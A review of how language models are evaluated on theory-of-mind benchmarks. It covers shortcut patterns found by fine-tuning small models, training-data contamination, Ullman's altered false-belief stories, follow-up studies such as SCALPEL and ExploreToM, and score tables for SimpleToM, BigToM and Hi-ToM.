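Soubki and Rambow argue that researchers should check benchmarks for patterns that a model might exploit but a person would not. They call this machine validation. Researchers can take precautions when they design a benchmark, such as asking each question in several ways, or they can look for suspicious patterns in the finished text. About half of the 16 papers in their survey discussed precautions at the design stage, but only six reported checking the finished benchmark. Only one, the OpenToM paper (2024), described a step to find and correct such patterns.

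Five of the 16 studies found that a model beat people on at least one measure. These were the studies of BigToM, SimpleToM, EPITOME (a set of 446 handwritten questions), Street and colleagues' higher-order statements, and the tests used by Strachan's team. None of the five carried out machine validation. SimpleToM is included only because Soubki and Rambow guessed how people would do on it.

They then ran their own check on four benchmarks, chosen "somewhat arbitrarily" to include some with low scores and some with high. They fine-tuned three small models on part of each benchmark and tested them on the rest. The largest, Flan-T5-base, has about 248 million parameters, roughly 1/700 as many as GPT-3. Few people would expect a model that small to be good at working out what others think, so if it gets almost every answer right after some training, the benchmark is either very easy or contains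 a pattern that gives the answers away.

| Benchmark and type of question | BERT | GPT-2 | Flan-T5-base | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleToM, mental state | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SimpleToM, judgment | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SimpleToM, behaviour | 96% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| BigToM, initial belief not stated | 95% | 98% | 98% | 97% |
| BigToM, initial belief stated | 83% | 97% | 98% | 93% |
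| FANToM, yes or no | 65% | 66% | 66% | 66% |
| FANToM, multiple choice | 49% | 50% | 50% | 49% |
| Common-ToM | 58% | 58% | 68% | 61% |

BERT's 83% comes from unstable training, which Soubki and Rambow think they could have fixed. They conclude that the benchmarks with high scores are easier than the others, probably because of misleading patterns in the text.

The explanation that models exploit simple patterns is convincing for SimpleToM. Every model scored 100% in every run on two of its three question types, which suggests that the pattern is very simple. For example, if the character in every story is unaware of something, the right answer to whether they know about it is always "no", and a model could learn that without reading the stories.

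### Did the larger models use these patterns?

A small model trained on thousands of questions can learn a pattern that a model without that training has had no chance to discover. This seems to have happened with BigToM. On the version that doesn't state the character's initial belief, the trained small models averaged 97%, people averaged 86%, and GPT-4, without that training, averaged 84.5%. Easy questions can't fully explain the 97%, because people got 14% of them wrong. The small models seem to have learned something that people don't use, and GPT-4 probably didn't use it much either, since it did no better than people.

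The small models may have learned from training which answers count as correct on unclear questions, rather than picking up on a flaw in the wording. Some BigToM questions are unclear, such as whether Mei's dive shows that she missed what the octopus did, and people taking the test have to guess the intended answer. The models may also have seen other versions of the test stories. Soubki and Rambow made sure that no SimpleToM scenario appeared in both the training and the test questions, but they describe no such precaution for BigToM, where many questions share a story.

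Other BigToM questions are probably just easy. If the story mentions that Noor didn't see her colleague swap the milk, a model can learn to answer with the old belief whenever it reads "didn't see". This is a pattern in the text, but it is also the rule a person would use. We can't tell from fine-tuning whether a model has learned a trick or a simple piece of theory of mind, because both would produce the same score.

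A benchmark's result on this check depends partly on which model the researchers train, which makes the low scores on FANToM hard to interpret. The small models scored 49% on the multiple-choice questions, no better than guessing, so they had learned nothing useful from them. One possible reason is that they could read only 512 tokens at a time, or about 380 words, and would have missed part of any longer conversation. The much larger Flan-T5-XL did learn from FANToM when Kim and colleagues fine-tuned it, so the benchmark does contain patterns that a model can learn, though they are not necessarily misleading.

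The link between high scores and missing checks is also less certain than it seems. If checking had nothing to do with the results, all five studies in which a model beat people would still fall among the ten without a check about 6% of the time, or 9% excluding SimpleToM. Three of the five used handwritten tests with 70, 105 and 446 questions, which are small for fine-tuning. The researchers may have skipped the check for that reason, and their models may have done well because of something else.

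Beating people on one measure is also an easy standard to meet. In zero-shot tests, the best model's average was below people's on all four of these benchmarks that have human scores, by 12 points on EPITOME. GPT-4 did beat people on BigToM, by 89.7% to 86%, after seeing a worked example. The survey also lists ToMBench among the benchmarks where no model beat people, although GPT-4 outscored them on its false-belief questions. Moving ToMBench to the other group would strengthen the link or break it, depending on whether ToMBench counts as checked.

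Soubki and Rambow acknowledge that their conclusions are less certain because they tested only a few models and benchmarks. Their practical advice, which doesn't depend on those conclusions, is to always train a small model on a new benchmark and to investigate the benchmark if the model does surprisingly well. They warn that a benchmark that passes this check may still contain misleading patterns.

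### Stories seen in training

A model may also do well because it saw the test in training. Researchers publish most benchmarks online, where AI companies collect training data. *XToM* (2025), a paper on a multilingual benchmark, says that most existing benchmarks are probably in language models' training data. *Understanding Large Language Models* makes the same point about older theory-of-mind tests and GPT-4. Outsiders can rarely confirm this. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that its researchers could not determine whether the models had already seen the public test sets they used.

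Researchers can, however, check whether a model has memorised a benchmark's text. *MuSeToM* (2026), which presents a benchmark built from BigToM and OpenToM stories, reports two such checks. In one, the researchers named the original benchmark and asked a model for an example from it, with the answer. In the other, they gave a model the first sentence of a story and asked for the next one. They found no sign of direct contamination in the stories they sampled, but they don't rule it out. These checks are good at catching a model that can recite a story, but less good at catching one that has learned from a story without remembering its exact words.

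Models do recognise the general type of story. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* reports that reasoning models sometimes note, while working out an answer, that the story is a classic false-belief test. Claude did so with a story in which Adu leaves a flower on a chest and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while Adu is out. The flower is in plain view when Adu comes back, so he should look on the suitcase, but Claude gave the usual answer to such tests, the chest.

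The researchers didn't think that recognising the test could explain the models' high scores, because the models had also improved on other kinds of task, such as explaining jokes and white lies. That is a fair argument about the overall improvement, but it doesn't apply to the Sally–Anne questions. The researchers concede that the models may have done so well on those because the test is famous.

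Results for ParaphrasedToMi, which the same paper reprints from Kim and colleagues, also suggest that some models expect a false belief. OpenAI's o1-preview (2024) answered 100% of the false-belief questions correctly but only 36% of the true-belief ones. The smaller o3-mini was fairly balanced at its lowest effort setting, with 62.5% and 65.5%, but came close to the fridge program at its highest. More reasoning therefore pushed it towards the false-belief answer even when the character knew the truth. A model that had read many Sally–Anne stories might well behave like this. Not every model did, however. With o1, more effort improved the true-belief score from 37% to 49%, and QwQ, an Alibaba reasoning model, did much better on true beliefs than on false ones.

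Hu and colleagues describe a further problem, which they call "training away". If a company updates a model with the failures that researchers publish, its scores could improve without the model gaining the ability being tested. Similarly, a program that multiplies by looking up answers in a table would score better each time its owner added a missing answer, but it would never learn to multiply. New test questions help only until the company updates the model with those as well. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend testing models that anyone can download, because a downloaded copy doesn't change.

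They present this as a risk and don't measure how often it happens. GPT-4 changed after its release, but its FANToM score fell between June and October 2023.

### How much has this raised scores?

None of these studies measures how many points a commercial model has gained from contamination. The closest to a deliberate test is an experiment in which Sclar and colleagues trained Curie on 6,000 ToMi examples. The model reached 98.5% on the benchmark but still failed simple variations. However, this training was concentrated on ToMi, whereas a published benchmark is a tiny part of the text that a commercial model learns from, so ordinary contamination could have a much smaller effect.

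Researchers can also estimate the effect by testing models on new stories. GPT-4 can't have remembered the endings of Kosinski's 40 tasks, because they were new, but it may have learned from similar stories. That is much harder to rule out, since the Sally–Anne test appears in so many papers and textbooks.

Getachew and Saparov (2025), in *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, compared how models do on the Sally–Anne story and on random ones. Their program, StorySim, generates stories about people moving between rooms, and the model has to work out where one character thinks another is. No five-word sequence from a sample of these stories appeared in C4, a large collection of web text that developers often use for training. GPT-4 and the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 both scored 100% on the exact Sally–Anne set-up, but 75% and 87% on random stories of the same length. Twelve students averaged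 96% on StorySim stories, so people don't find them especially hard.

These gaps of 25 and 13 points are the most direct evidence here that familiarity helps. They probably overstate its effect, because the random stories differ from Sally–Anne in other ways. For example, the character in the random stories has to keep track of a person instead of an object, and the events follow a less tidy order. A fairer comparison would keep the structure of the Sally–Anne story and change everything else.

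Newer models do well on recently written stories of the classic kinds, such as those in CogToM. Memorising old test stories can't fully explain this, although GPT-5.1, which wrote most of CogToM's stories, may have stayed close to the old ones. On random StorySim stories with 100 events and second-order questions, GPT-5.4 (2026) was only 9 points ahead of GPT-4. But those stories require so much tracking of who was where that the small improvement may have little to do with their unfamiliarity.

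## Altered versions of familiar stories

An altered story is a familiar test story with a small change that reverses or removes the usual answer. A model that works out what the character believes should change its answer, but one that does well only because it has read many similar stories will probably repeat the old one. Much of the case against theory of mind in language models rests on altered stories.

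### The transparent bag

*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) starts from one of Kosinski's unexpected-contents stories, in which a bag full of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag and can't see inside it. She reads the label, so she should believe that the bag contains chocolate. GPT-3.5 gave that answer a probability of 99%.

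In the altered version, the bag is made of transparent plastic. Sam can see the popcorn, so the label shouldn't mislead her, and the right answer changes to "popcorn". GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95%.

Ullman wrote four altered versions of this story and four of another, in which Mark moves John's cat from a basket to a box while John is at school. GPT-3.5 had to complete two sentences for each version. One was about the character's belief, such as "She believes that the bag is full of…" or "John thinks that the cat is in the…". The other was about something that follows from the belief, such as "John will look for the cat in the…" or, because Sam is delighted to have found the bag, "She loves eating…". The table shows the probability that GPT-3.5 gave to the wrong answer.

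| Alteration | What the character should know | Belief sentence | Other sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Sam can see the popcorn | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | The label tells her nothing | 98% | 78% |
| A friend Sam believes has told her to ignore the label | The bag contains popcorn | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | The bag contains popcorn | 87% | 63% |
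| The cat's containers are transparent | John can see the cat | 94% | 90% |
| The cat is *on* the containers, not *in* them | John can see the cat | 97% | 74% |
| Mark phones John to say he is going to move the cat | John has heard the plan | 97% | 94% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Mark knows where he put it | 99% | 54% |

GPT-3.5 preferred the wrong answer in 15 of the 16 cases. The exception was "She loves eating…" in the story with the transparent bag. An early version of the paper reported a mistake there too, because an accidental extra space before "Sam finds the bag" in the prompt had changed the model's answer.

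In every row, the wrong answer was more probable after "believes" or "thinks" than in the other sentence. Trott and colleagues found a similar tendency in GPT-3, which leaned towards attributing a false belief when the sentence used "thinks". The wording may have made these stories harder for GPT-3.5, but it can't be the main cause of its errors, since the model also got seven of the eight other sentences wrong.

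Eight stories are too few to show how often a model fails, but Ullman argues that the average matters less than the failures. Suppose a machine solves 100 problems like 5 × 5 and then fails on 213 × 261. Its average is about 99%, but the failure suggests that it never learned a general way to multiply. The argument is good if the harder problem requires only the general method. But many people who can multiply would get 213 × 261 wrong in their heads because they would lose track of the digits. The replies to Ullman are largely about whether altered stories are hard for a similar reason.

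### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4

Shapira and colleagues turned the eight alterations into a larger test and gave it to GPT-4 and other models as part of a study of six data sets. The table compares the best score on each data set with the score for always giving the most common answer.

| Data set | What it asks about | Best score | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle COPA | How moving triangles and circles feel or why they act | 96% (Flan-T5-XXL) | 52% |
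| SocialIQa | Motives and reactions in everyday situations | 79% (GPT-4) | 36% |
| ToMi | Sally–Anne stories | 70% (GPT-4 and GPT-3.5) | 56% |
| Epistemic reasoning | Whether one statement about knowledge or belief follows from another | 63% (three Jurassic-2 models) | 63% |
| FauxPas-EAI | Faux pas, with all four questions right | 27% (GPT-4) | 30% |
| Adv-CSFB | Original and altered false-belief stories | 79% (davinci-003) | not given |

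For Adv-CSFB, researchers wrote up to four altered versions of each of Kosinski's 40 stories. On the original unexpected-transfer stories, GPT-4 answered 97.5% of the belief questions correctly. It scored 83.3% when someone had told the character about the move and 68.8% when the question was about the person who had moved the object. GPT-4 scored 0% when the containers were transparent or when the object was on them instead of in them.

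A model that guessed between two containers would get about half of these right. GPT-4 scored zero, so its errors were systematic. It kept giving the answer that would have been right in the original story.

The older davinci-002 did much better on the same alterations, scoring 66.7% for transparent containers and 71.4% for objects placed on top. This doesn't show that it understood the stories better. The pantry program, which always names the object's real location, would answer all these altered stories correctly and all the ordinary false-belief stories incorrectly. Davinci-002 may have had a similar bias, since it solved only 5% of Kosinski's tasks. Researchers therefore need to score altered stories together with the originals, just as they need true-belief controls for false-belief stories.

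Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failures. People seldom write down what is obvious, and a character who correctly sees what is in front of her makes a dull story, so models may have learned to expect a surprise. Companies also train chat models to be helpful, which may lead a model to treat every detail as relevant, including a label that the character can't read. The researchers conclude that the models rely on shallow rules of thumb. They also conclude that a model that fails even one theory-of-mind task does not have theory of mind in general, a standard that many adults would not meet either.

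### People fail some of them too

Ullman called the alterations trivial but did not test people on them. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* reports a side experiment that did. It used three unexpected-transfer stories, each in its original form and with four of the alterations. Of the 757 people who took part, about 150 saw each kind of alteration.

In one story, Lucy puts a carton of orange juice in the cupboard and goes to school. Mia then moves the juice to the fridge. The transparent version uses a plastic box and a glass-fronted cabinet. In another version, the juice is on top of the cupboard and then on top of the fridge, and Lucy looks around the kitchen when she comes back.

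People did well on the version in which Mia tells Lucy her plan and on the one with a question about Mia herself. They failed the other two, often answering that Lucy would look where she had left the juice. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed those two as well, and also the version in which Mia tells Lucy her plan. Hu and colleagues point out that the models did significantly worse than people overall.

GPT-4's trouble with stories in which a character is told about the move is odd, because it scored 83.3% on similar stories in Adv-CSFB. GPT-4 also had to pass a control in which Mark tells John about the move by phone to solve any of the transfer tasks in Kosinski's *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks*. In the juice story, Mia only announces that she is going to move the juice, and the story still ends by saying that Lucy doesn't know what happened in the kitchen. This wording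 may explain why the result differs from Kosinski's, but it probably doesn't explain why it differs from the Adv-CSFB score, because that benchmark followed Ullman's version.

Strachan's team noticed that people failed the versions in which Lucy can discover the truth only after she comes back, and passed those in which the character already knows about the move or the plan before returning. The question was where Lucy will look for the juice "when Lucy comes back home", and someone could reasonably picture her heading for the old place before she notices anything. The phrase "look for" also suggests that she hasn't seen the juice yet, since nobody has to look for a carton in plain view. Some of the answers marked wrong may therefore reflect sensible readings of an unclear question.

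Hu and colleagues cite this experiment when discussing the transparent popcorn bag, but none of the 757 participants read a story about a mislabelled container. They might have found the popcorn story easier, because it includes the words "you can see what is inside".

### Extra demands and misleading hints

An auxiliary demand is something a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. Hu and colleagues, who include Ullman, now argue that altered stories can add such demands. To answer the question about the transparent bag, a reader has to know what "transparent" means and use that to work out what Sam can see. A model that doesn't know the word could fail even if it can reason about beliefs. Child psychologists have had a similar debate. When they reduced the auxiliary demands of their tasks, some young children showed abilities they had seemed to lack.

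Written stories can also contain misleading hints. A child watching puppets can decide what to pay attention to, but a writer chooses every sentence of a story, and readers assume each one is there for a reason. In one Adv-CSFB story, a hard drive contains audio files but is "confusingly" labeled "video files". An engineer's boss tells her to ignore the label, so according to the answer key she believes her boss. But the word "confusingly" leads readers to expect that someone will be confused. People probably notice such hints too, but Hu and colleagues think that people who know they are taking a test may be better than models at ignoring them.

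Ma and colleagues question whether the transparent bag tests theory of mind. They think the reader must know what a transparent bag reveals and judge whether Sam will trust the label or her own eyes. The second judgement is easy with popcorn and chocolate, but if a transparent jar of sugar were labelled "salt", most people would believe the label. Whether transparency changes the right answer depends on what is in the container, so a benchmark that applies the same alteration to every story can produce some doubtful answers.

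Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024) tested which of these demands causes the failures by supplying the missing inferences one at a time in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*. They used 14 transparent-container stories from Adv-CSFB, on which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had each scored 18.8%, and collected 20 answers to every version. In one story, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam" and is delighted. The model has to complete "She loves eating…" with either "ice cream" or "jam".

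| Wording | GPT-3.5 (2023) | GPT-4 (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 22% | 20% |
| The container is transparent and "anyone can see inside" | 19% | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She looks and recognises what the label says | not tested | 27% |
| She looks and visualises what is inside | not tested | 56% |
| She looks and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |

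Explaining what "transparent" means made no difference, which counts against the simplest form of the auxiliary-demand reply, that the models didn't understand the word. Adding that Anna looks at the container helped a little, and adding that she recognises its contents helped GPT-4 greatly. Just mentioning a mental process was not enough, since GPT-4 scored only 56% when Anna visualised what was inside.

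Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 failed to infer that someone who looks at a transparent container recognises what is in it. They also think GPT-4 is unlikely to be relying only on pattern matching, because it passed the last wording, which is no closer to the familiar test than the versions it failed.

The phrase "recognises what is inside" supplies what the alteration had left the model to infer, so it arguably almost gives the answer away. GPT-4 still had to disregard the label and connect Anna's delight with the ice cream, and it usually did.

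The missing inference could be an auxiliary demand or a part of theory of mind. Pi and colleagues call it arguably a crucial part, and the ATOMS classification includes what people perceive as one of its seven categories. That seems right, because working out what someone knows from what she can see is hard to separate from reasoning about her mind. On this view, GPT-4's failures on the transparent containers were real but narrow failures of theory of mind. It had trouble inferring what Anna knew from what she saw, and much less trouble once it had been told what she knew.

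### New alterations for reasoning models

The results for GPT-4 are now more than three years old, and newer models may have been trained on Ullman's stories. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, published in January 2026, therefore uses a newly written story for each of the eight alterations. It tests GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, xAI's Grok 3 mini, and Claude with its reasoning switched on and off.

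Seven of the stories have published scores. Each story has two questions, and nearly right or corrected answers get half marks. The table shows the average for each story.

| Alteration | Claude, reasoning on | Claude, reasoning off | GPT-5 | DeepSeek R1 | Grok 3 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| See-through box with a misleading label | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Character cannot read | 100% | 75% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
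| Friend corrects the label | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Character wrote the label | 100% | 50% | 75% | 100% | 75% |
| Transparent containers | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| "On" instead of "in" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Character is told of the move | 100% | 75% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Excluding the two stories that nearly every model failed, Claude scored 100% on the remaining ten questions with reasoning and 70% without it. Without reasoning, it got no answer completely wrong but received half marks for six that were only nearly right or needed correcting. This fits the researchers' view that reasoning mainly makes models more reliable, but ten questions are too few to tell how large the benefit is.

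The models failed on two stories. In one, Adu leaves a flower in a transparent plastic bag of water, and Lin moves it to an aquarium while Adu is at school. In the other, the story about the flower on the chest, Lin moves the flower onto a suitcase. In both, Adu should see the flower as soon as he comes back, but the models mostly answered that he would look where he had left it.

The researchers suggest that these stories are easy only for someone who can picture the scene. People do this so naturally that they may not realise how much it helps, while a model has to infer from the text that an object in a transparent bag or on top of a suitcase is visible.

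That can't be the whole explanation, because three of the reasoning models got full marks on the see-through shoe box, which is no easier to picture than a plastic bag. The shoe-box story states that "you can see what is inside", whereas the flower stories leave the reader to infer this. They also add that Adu "doesn't know what happened in the room when he was away". This is literally true even if he can now see the flower, since he doesn't know how it got there, but it sounds as if his belief is out of date. In the suitcase story, Claude's reasoning treated Adu's ignorance of the move as the key point.

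The two items are therefore less fair than most of the others. The suitcase story also leaves out a sentence from Ullman's version in which John looks around the room, so readers aren't told that Adu looks at anything. Strachan's team kept a similar sentence in their stories, and people still often gave the old location. No one has tested the new stories on people, but many people would probably make the same mistake as the models.

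A fairer version would leave out the remark about what Adu doesn't know, mention that he looks around, and ask where he thinks the flower is now. If models still answered "on the chest" when most people didn't, they would most likely be following the pattern of the familiar story.

The story about a character who can't read has a different problem, which is that it doesn't give enough information to answer the question. Jake wants to drive to Leiden and sees a road sign he can't read, and the model has to say which way he will turn. The right answer is presumably that nobody can tell. GPT-5 scored zero on that question, its only complete failure outside the suitcase story. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and the leading models of late 2026 may no longer make any of these mistakes.

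### Searching for stories that models fail

Researchers can also use a program to search for difficult stories, as Melanie Sclar and colleagues did in 2024 with ExploreToM. The program builds stories from a fixed set of actions, such as entering a room, moving an object or telling someone something. It tracks what each character has seen and heard, so it can work out the right answers itself.

There are too many possible stories to try them all, so the program uses A* search, a standard method for exploring the most promising options first, which here are the stories the tested model is likely to get wrong. The program starts with short sequences of actions, checks how well the model answers questions about them, and extends the ones it estimates could lead to harder stories. Another language model can then turn the list of actions into a more natural story.

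GPT-4o's accuracy is as low as 9% in one report of the results and 74% in another summary. Both figures can be right because the score depends on how the stories were selected. Suppose a model would answer correctly on 90% of the stories a program could write. If the program tries 10,000 stories and keeps only the 1,000 that the model gets wrong, the model scores 0% on those, but it would score about 90% on 1,000 stories chosen at random. If the program looked for difficult stories but kept some that the model gets right, the score would fall in between.

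When a program selects stories because a model fails them, a very low score shows that the program can find failures, but not how common they are. Some of those failures may also be random. In an extreme case, all the stories are equally hard and the model has a 10% chance of a random slip on each one. A program that keeps only the stories the model got wrong would report a score of 0%, but the model would score about 90% if asked the same questions again. Researchers can check for this by retesting the model on the selected stories.

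Selection also makes it harder to compare models. If a program picks stories because GPT-4o failed them, GPT-4o is at a disadvantage against a model that was not used in the selection. If the program searches for each model's weaknesses separately, the models take different tests. A fair ranking needs stories chosen without looking at the answers of any model being compared.

People who write alterations by hand also choose which ones to report. Ullman mentions trying more cases than the paper describes, so 15 wrong answers out of 16 is not a reliable estimate of GPT-3.5's failure rate on altered stories. That doesn't matter much for the argument about multiplication, because a single clear failure could show that a model lacks a general method. But a company that wants to know how often its model will misjudge what a customer believes would need to test it on a sample of the situations its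 customers describe.

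## How much reasoning a story demands

To answer a question about the transparent bag, a reader has to work out what Sam can see before considering what she believes. This step from seeing to believing is part of a longer chain. What a person perceives shapes what they believe, their beliefs and desires lead them to act, and others judge the act partly by what the person knew at the time. Two benchmarks that both test false beliefs can still cover different parts of this chain.

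*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) uses a story in which Mary picks up a can of Pringles in a supermarket and walks to the till. The crisps in the can are mouldy. The table adapts this story to the question types of two benchmarks.

| What the story tells the reader | Question | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Mary does not see the mould | Does she believe the crisps are fine? | BigToM |
| Mary does not see the mould | Will she pay or complain? | BigToM |
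| Mary pays, and the story doesn't mention whether she saw the mould | Does she believe the crisps are fine? | BigToM |
| Mary carries the closed can to the till | Is she aware of the mould? | SimpleToM |
| Mary carries the closed can to the till | Will she pay or complain? | SimpleToM |
| Mary carries the closed can to the till and pays | Was that reasonable? | SimpleToM |

Hi-ToM stays with perceptions and beliefs but nests the beliefs up to four deep.

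### From perception to belief and back

Gandhi and colleagues designed BigToM so that they could change one part of a story and leave the rest alone. Their causal template has a slot for each part: the setting, what the character wants, what she perceives and believes at first, an event that changes the facts, whether she notices the event, and what she does. By including some sentences and leaving out others, they made 25 versions of each of 200 stories, or 5,000 questions.

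GPT-4's paired score fell from 97% when it inferred beliefs from perceptions to 40% when it inferred them from actions. Working backwards is harder partly because the story gives less information. Suppose that Mei, the pearl diver, would dive for the oyster 90% of the time if she had missed the octopus, and 10% of the time if she had seen it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she missed it, given that she dives, is

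P(missed | dives) = 0.9m / (0.9m + 0.1(1 − m))

where m is how likely she was to miss it in the first place. If m is 50%, the answer is 90%. If the octopus was right in front of her and m is only 10%, the answer is 50%, and her dive leaves the reader guessing. The story gives no value for m. A reader who knows that Noor didn't see her colleague swap the milk needs no such estimate.

Missing information is only part of the explanation. Some versions of the stories also state the character's initial belief, such as that Mei thinks the oyster contains a pearl. That belief doesn't indicate whether she saw the octopus. In the tests by Gandhi and colleagues, adding such a sentence lowered GPT-4's score from 86% to 62% when the character's belief was true, and raised it from 53% to 77% when the belief was false. The paired score stayed at 40%. GPT-4 seems to have favoured whichever belief the story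 mentioned.

The human participants also had more help, because they saw a demonstration first. One worked example raised GPT-4's paired score on the versions without a stated belief from 40% to 53%, or to 58% if the example spelled out the reasoning. Gandhi and colleagues warn that a model can answer most of the questions by copying the example's reasoning, so the 58% may overstate GPT-4's ability.

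Newer models have nearly perfect scores on the easiest link, inferring what a character believes from what the character perceives. *Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from 2026, scored 99% on BigToM questions of this kind. The paper used only those questions, so the score doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 can also infer beliefs from actions.

### Knowing that Mary is unaware

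SimpleToM's stories are two sentences long and avoid words like "sees" and "believes", so the reader has to realise, for example, that nobody can see into a closed can. Language models wrote 3,600 stories, and Gu and colleagues kept the 1,147 that three annotators approved in every respect. Each story has three two-option questions.

| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
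|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 96.6% | 63.0% | 19.5% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview (2024) | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

GPT-5 predicted behaviour hardly better than GPT-4. Many of the scores in the last column are far below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that the models often answered as if Mary knew about the mould. In one story, for example, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. When the researchers told it to think step by step, it assumed that the neighbour knew about or suspected the snake, and it gave the same answer.

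Reminding the models of their own earlier answers helped more than step-by-step reasoning, which raised GPT-4o's score on behaviour from 49.5% to 62.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 67.0% to 77.2%. When the researchers put the awareness question and the model's answer to it back into the prompt, the scores rose to 82.8% and 96.9%. The models' main difficulty was taking Mary's ignorance into account unprompted, since they could usually draw the right conclusion from it once reminded.

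The judgement scores are harder to interpret. With the reminder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 24.9% to 84.1%, but Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta, reached only 25.8%. Paying was sensible given what Mary knew, but the purchase turned out badly, so a model that judged "reasonable" by the outcome would be marked wrong. Most people probably don't judge it that way, since Gu and colleagues report that people answer the three types of question more consistently than models do.

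The awareness scores may be too high, because the right answer is always "no". Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model in the study, scored 91.8%, while Llama-3.2-3B scored 62.1%. It seems unlikely that the smaller model understood the stories better. A habit of answering "no" probably explains much less of GPT-5's score, but only true-belief controls could rule it out.

In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) found the same pattern in three small open models. Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.4% on awareness, 28.9% on behaviour and 26.2% on judgement. The average, 51.5%, hides the gap between awareness and the other two. Gu and colleagues had reported 88.1%, 38.5% and 54.6% for the same model. Saxena and colleagues compared the probabilities the model gave to the two answers instead of having it write one, which may explain some of the difference.

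They also found that helping a model with one link can worsen its performance on another. An answered question from the same family of stories raised Llama's behaviour score to 66.0% but lowered its judgement score to 14.0%.

### A fourth-order question by hand

In the *HI-TOM* stories (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023), five characters leave a room one at a time, and some move an object before they go. Afterwards they may mislead each other about where it is. The questions run from zeroth order, about where the object really is, to fourth order.

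In one story, William, Jack, Charlotte, Noah and Hannah are in a hall with a carrot in a red basket. William leaves, then Jack, then Charlotte. Noah moves the carrot to a green envelope and leaves. Hannah moves it back to the red basket and leaves. They all meet in a waiting room, where Charlotte announces that the carrot is in the green envelope. Hannah then tells Charlotte privately that it is in a blue container. Where does Charlotte think Jack thinks Hannah thinks William thinks the carrot is?

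The model also gets a list of rules. Characters see everything that happens in a room until they leave it. They tend to believe a speaker who left the room later than they did, and everyone knows the order in which people left. Everyone hears public announcements, but only the listener hears a private message. The answer can be worked out from the innermost belief outwards:

1. William left before Charlotte, so he believes her announcement and thinks the carrot is in the green envelope.
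2. Hannah heard the announcement too and knows that William left before Charlotte, so she thinks he believes it.
3. Jack knows that Hannah heard the announcement and knows who left when, so he expects her to reach that conclusion about William.
4. Charlotte can work all this out about Jack. Hannah's private message changes what Charlotte herself believes, but she knows that William didn't hear it.

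The answer is the green envelope. To work this out, a reader has to remember the order in which five people left, who heard each claim, and who knows that they heard it. But a model that ignored every name except William's would also answer correctly.

The question is harder to answer if it stops at Hannah. Hannah left after Charlotte, so under the rules she has no reason to believe the announcement, and everyone can work that out. Jack last saw the carrot in the red basket while Hannah was there, so the answer should be the red basket. However, He and colleagues also assume that speakers expect all their listeners to believe them. Charlotte would then think she had fooled Hannah, which suggests the answer is the green envelope.

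### Why scores fall with each order

In 2023, GPT-4 was nearly perfect on zeroth-order questions, but its weakest results on fourth-order questions were just over 20%. It often gave the answer to a simpler question. About 60% of its fourth-order answers matched its first-order answer for the same story, although only 22% of the correct fourth-order answers did.

The table gives later results. Those for o3 and DeepSeek-R1 come from *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026). Those for GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash come from Lei and colleagues, who told the models to think step by step.

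| Model | Zeroth | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (2025) | 99.6% | 91.2% | 73.3% | 62.5% | 46.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 98.8% | 76.2% | 50.8% | 29.2% | 19.6% |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 100% | 88.8% | 60.0% | 68.8% | 71.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (2025) | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 85.0% | 83.8% |

GPT-5.4 did better at fourth order than at second, which would be strange if each extra belief made a question harder. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) reports a more extreme case, in which a small model trained without any fourth-order questions scored 73.3% at first order and 94.2% at fourth. The model had probably learned a shortcut, since working through nested beliefs one at a time would hardly be easier with four beliefs than with one.

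Part of the fall in scores comes from inconsistencies in the answer key. Hi-ToM contains each question twice, with different instructions, and *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two copies sometimes have different official answers. Of the 120 questions at each order, this affects none at zeroth or first, 35 at second, 48 at third and 55 at fourth. A model that gives the same answer to both copies can get only one right when the official answers differ, so it can score at most 85% at second order, 80% at third and 77% at fourth. Lei and colleagues' sample must have avoided these conflicts, because one of their methods scored 100% on it. The conflicts can't explain all of o3's drop to 46.7%.

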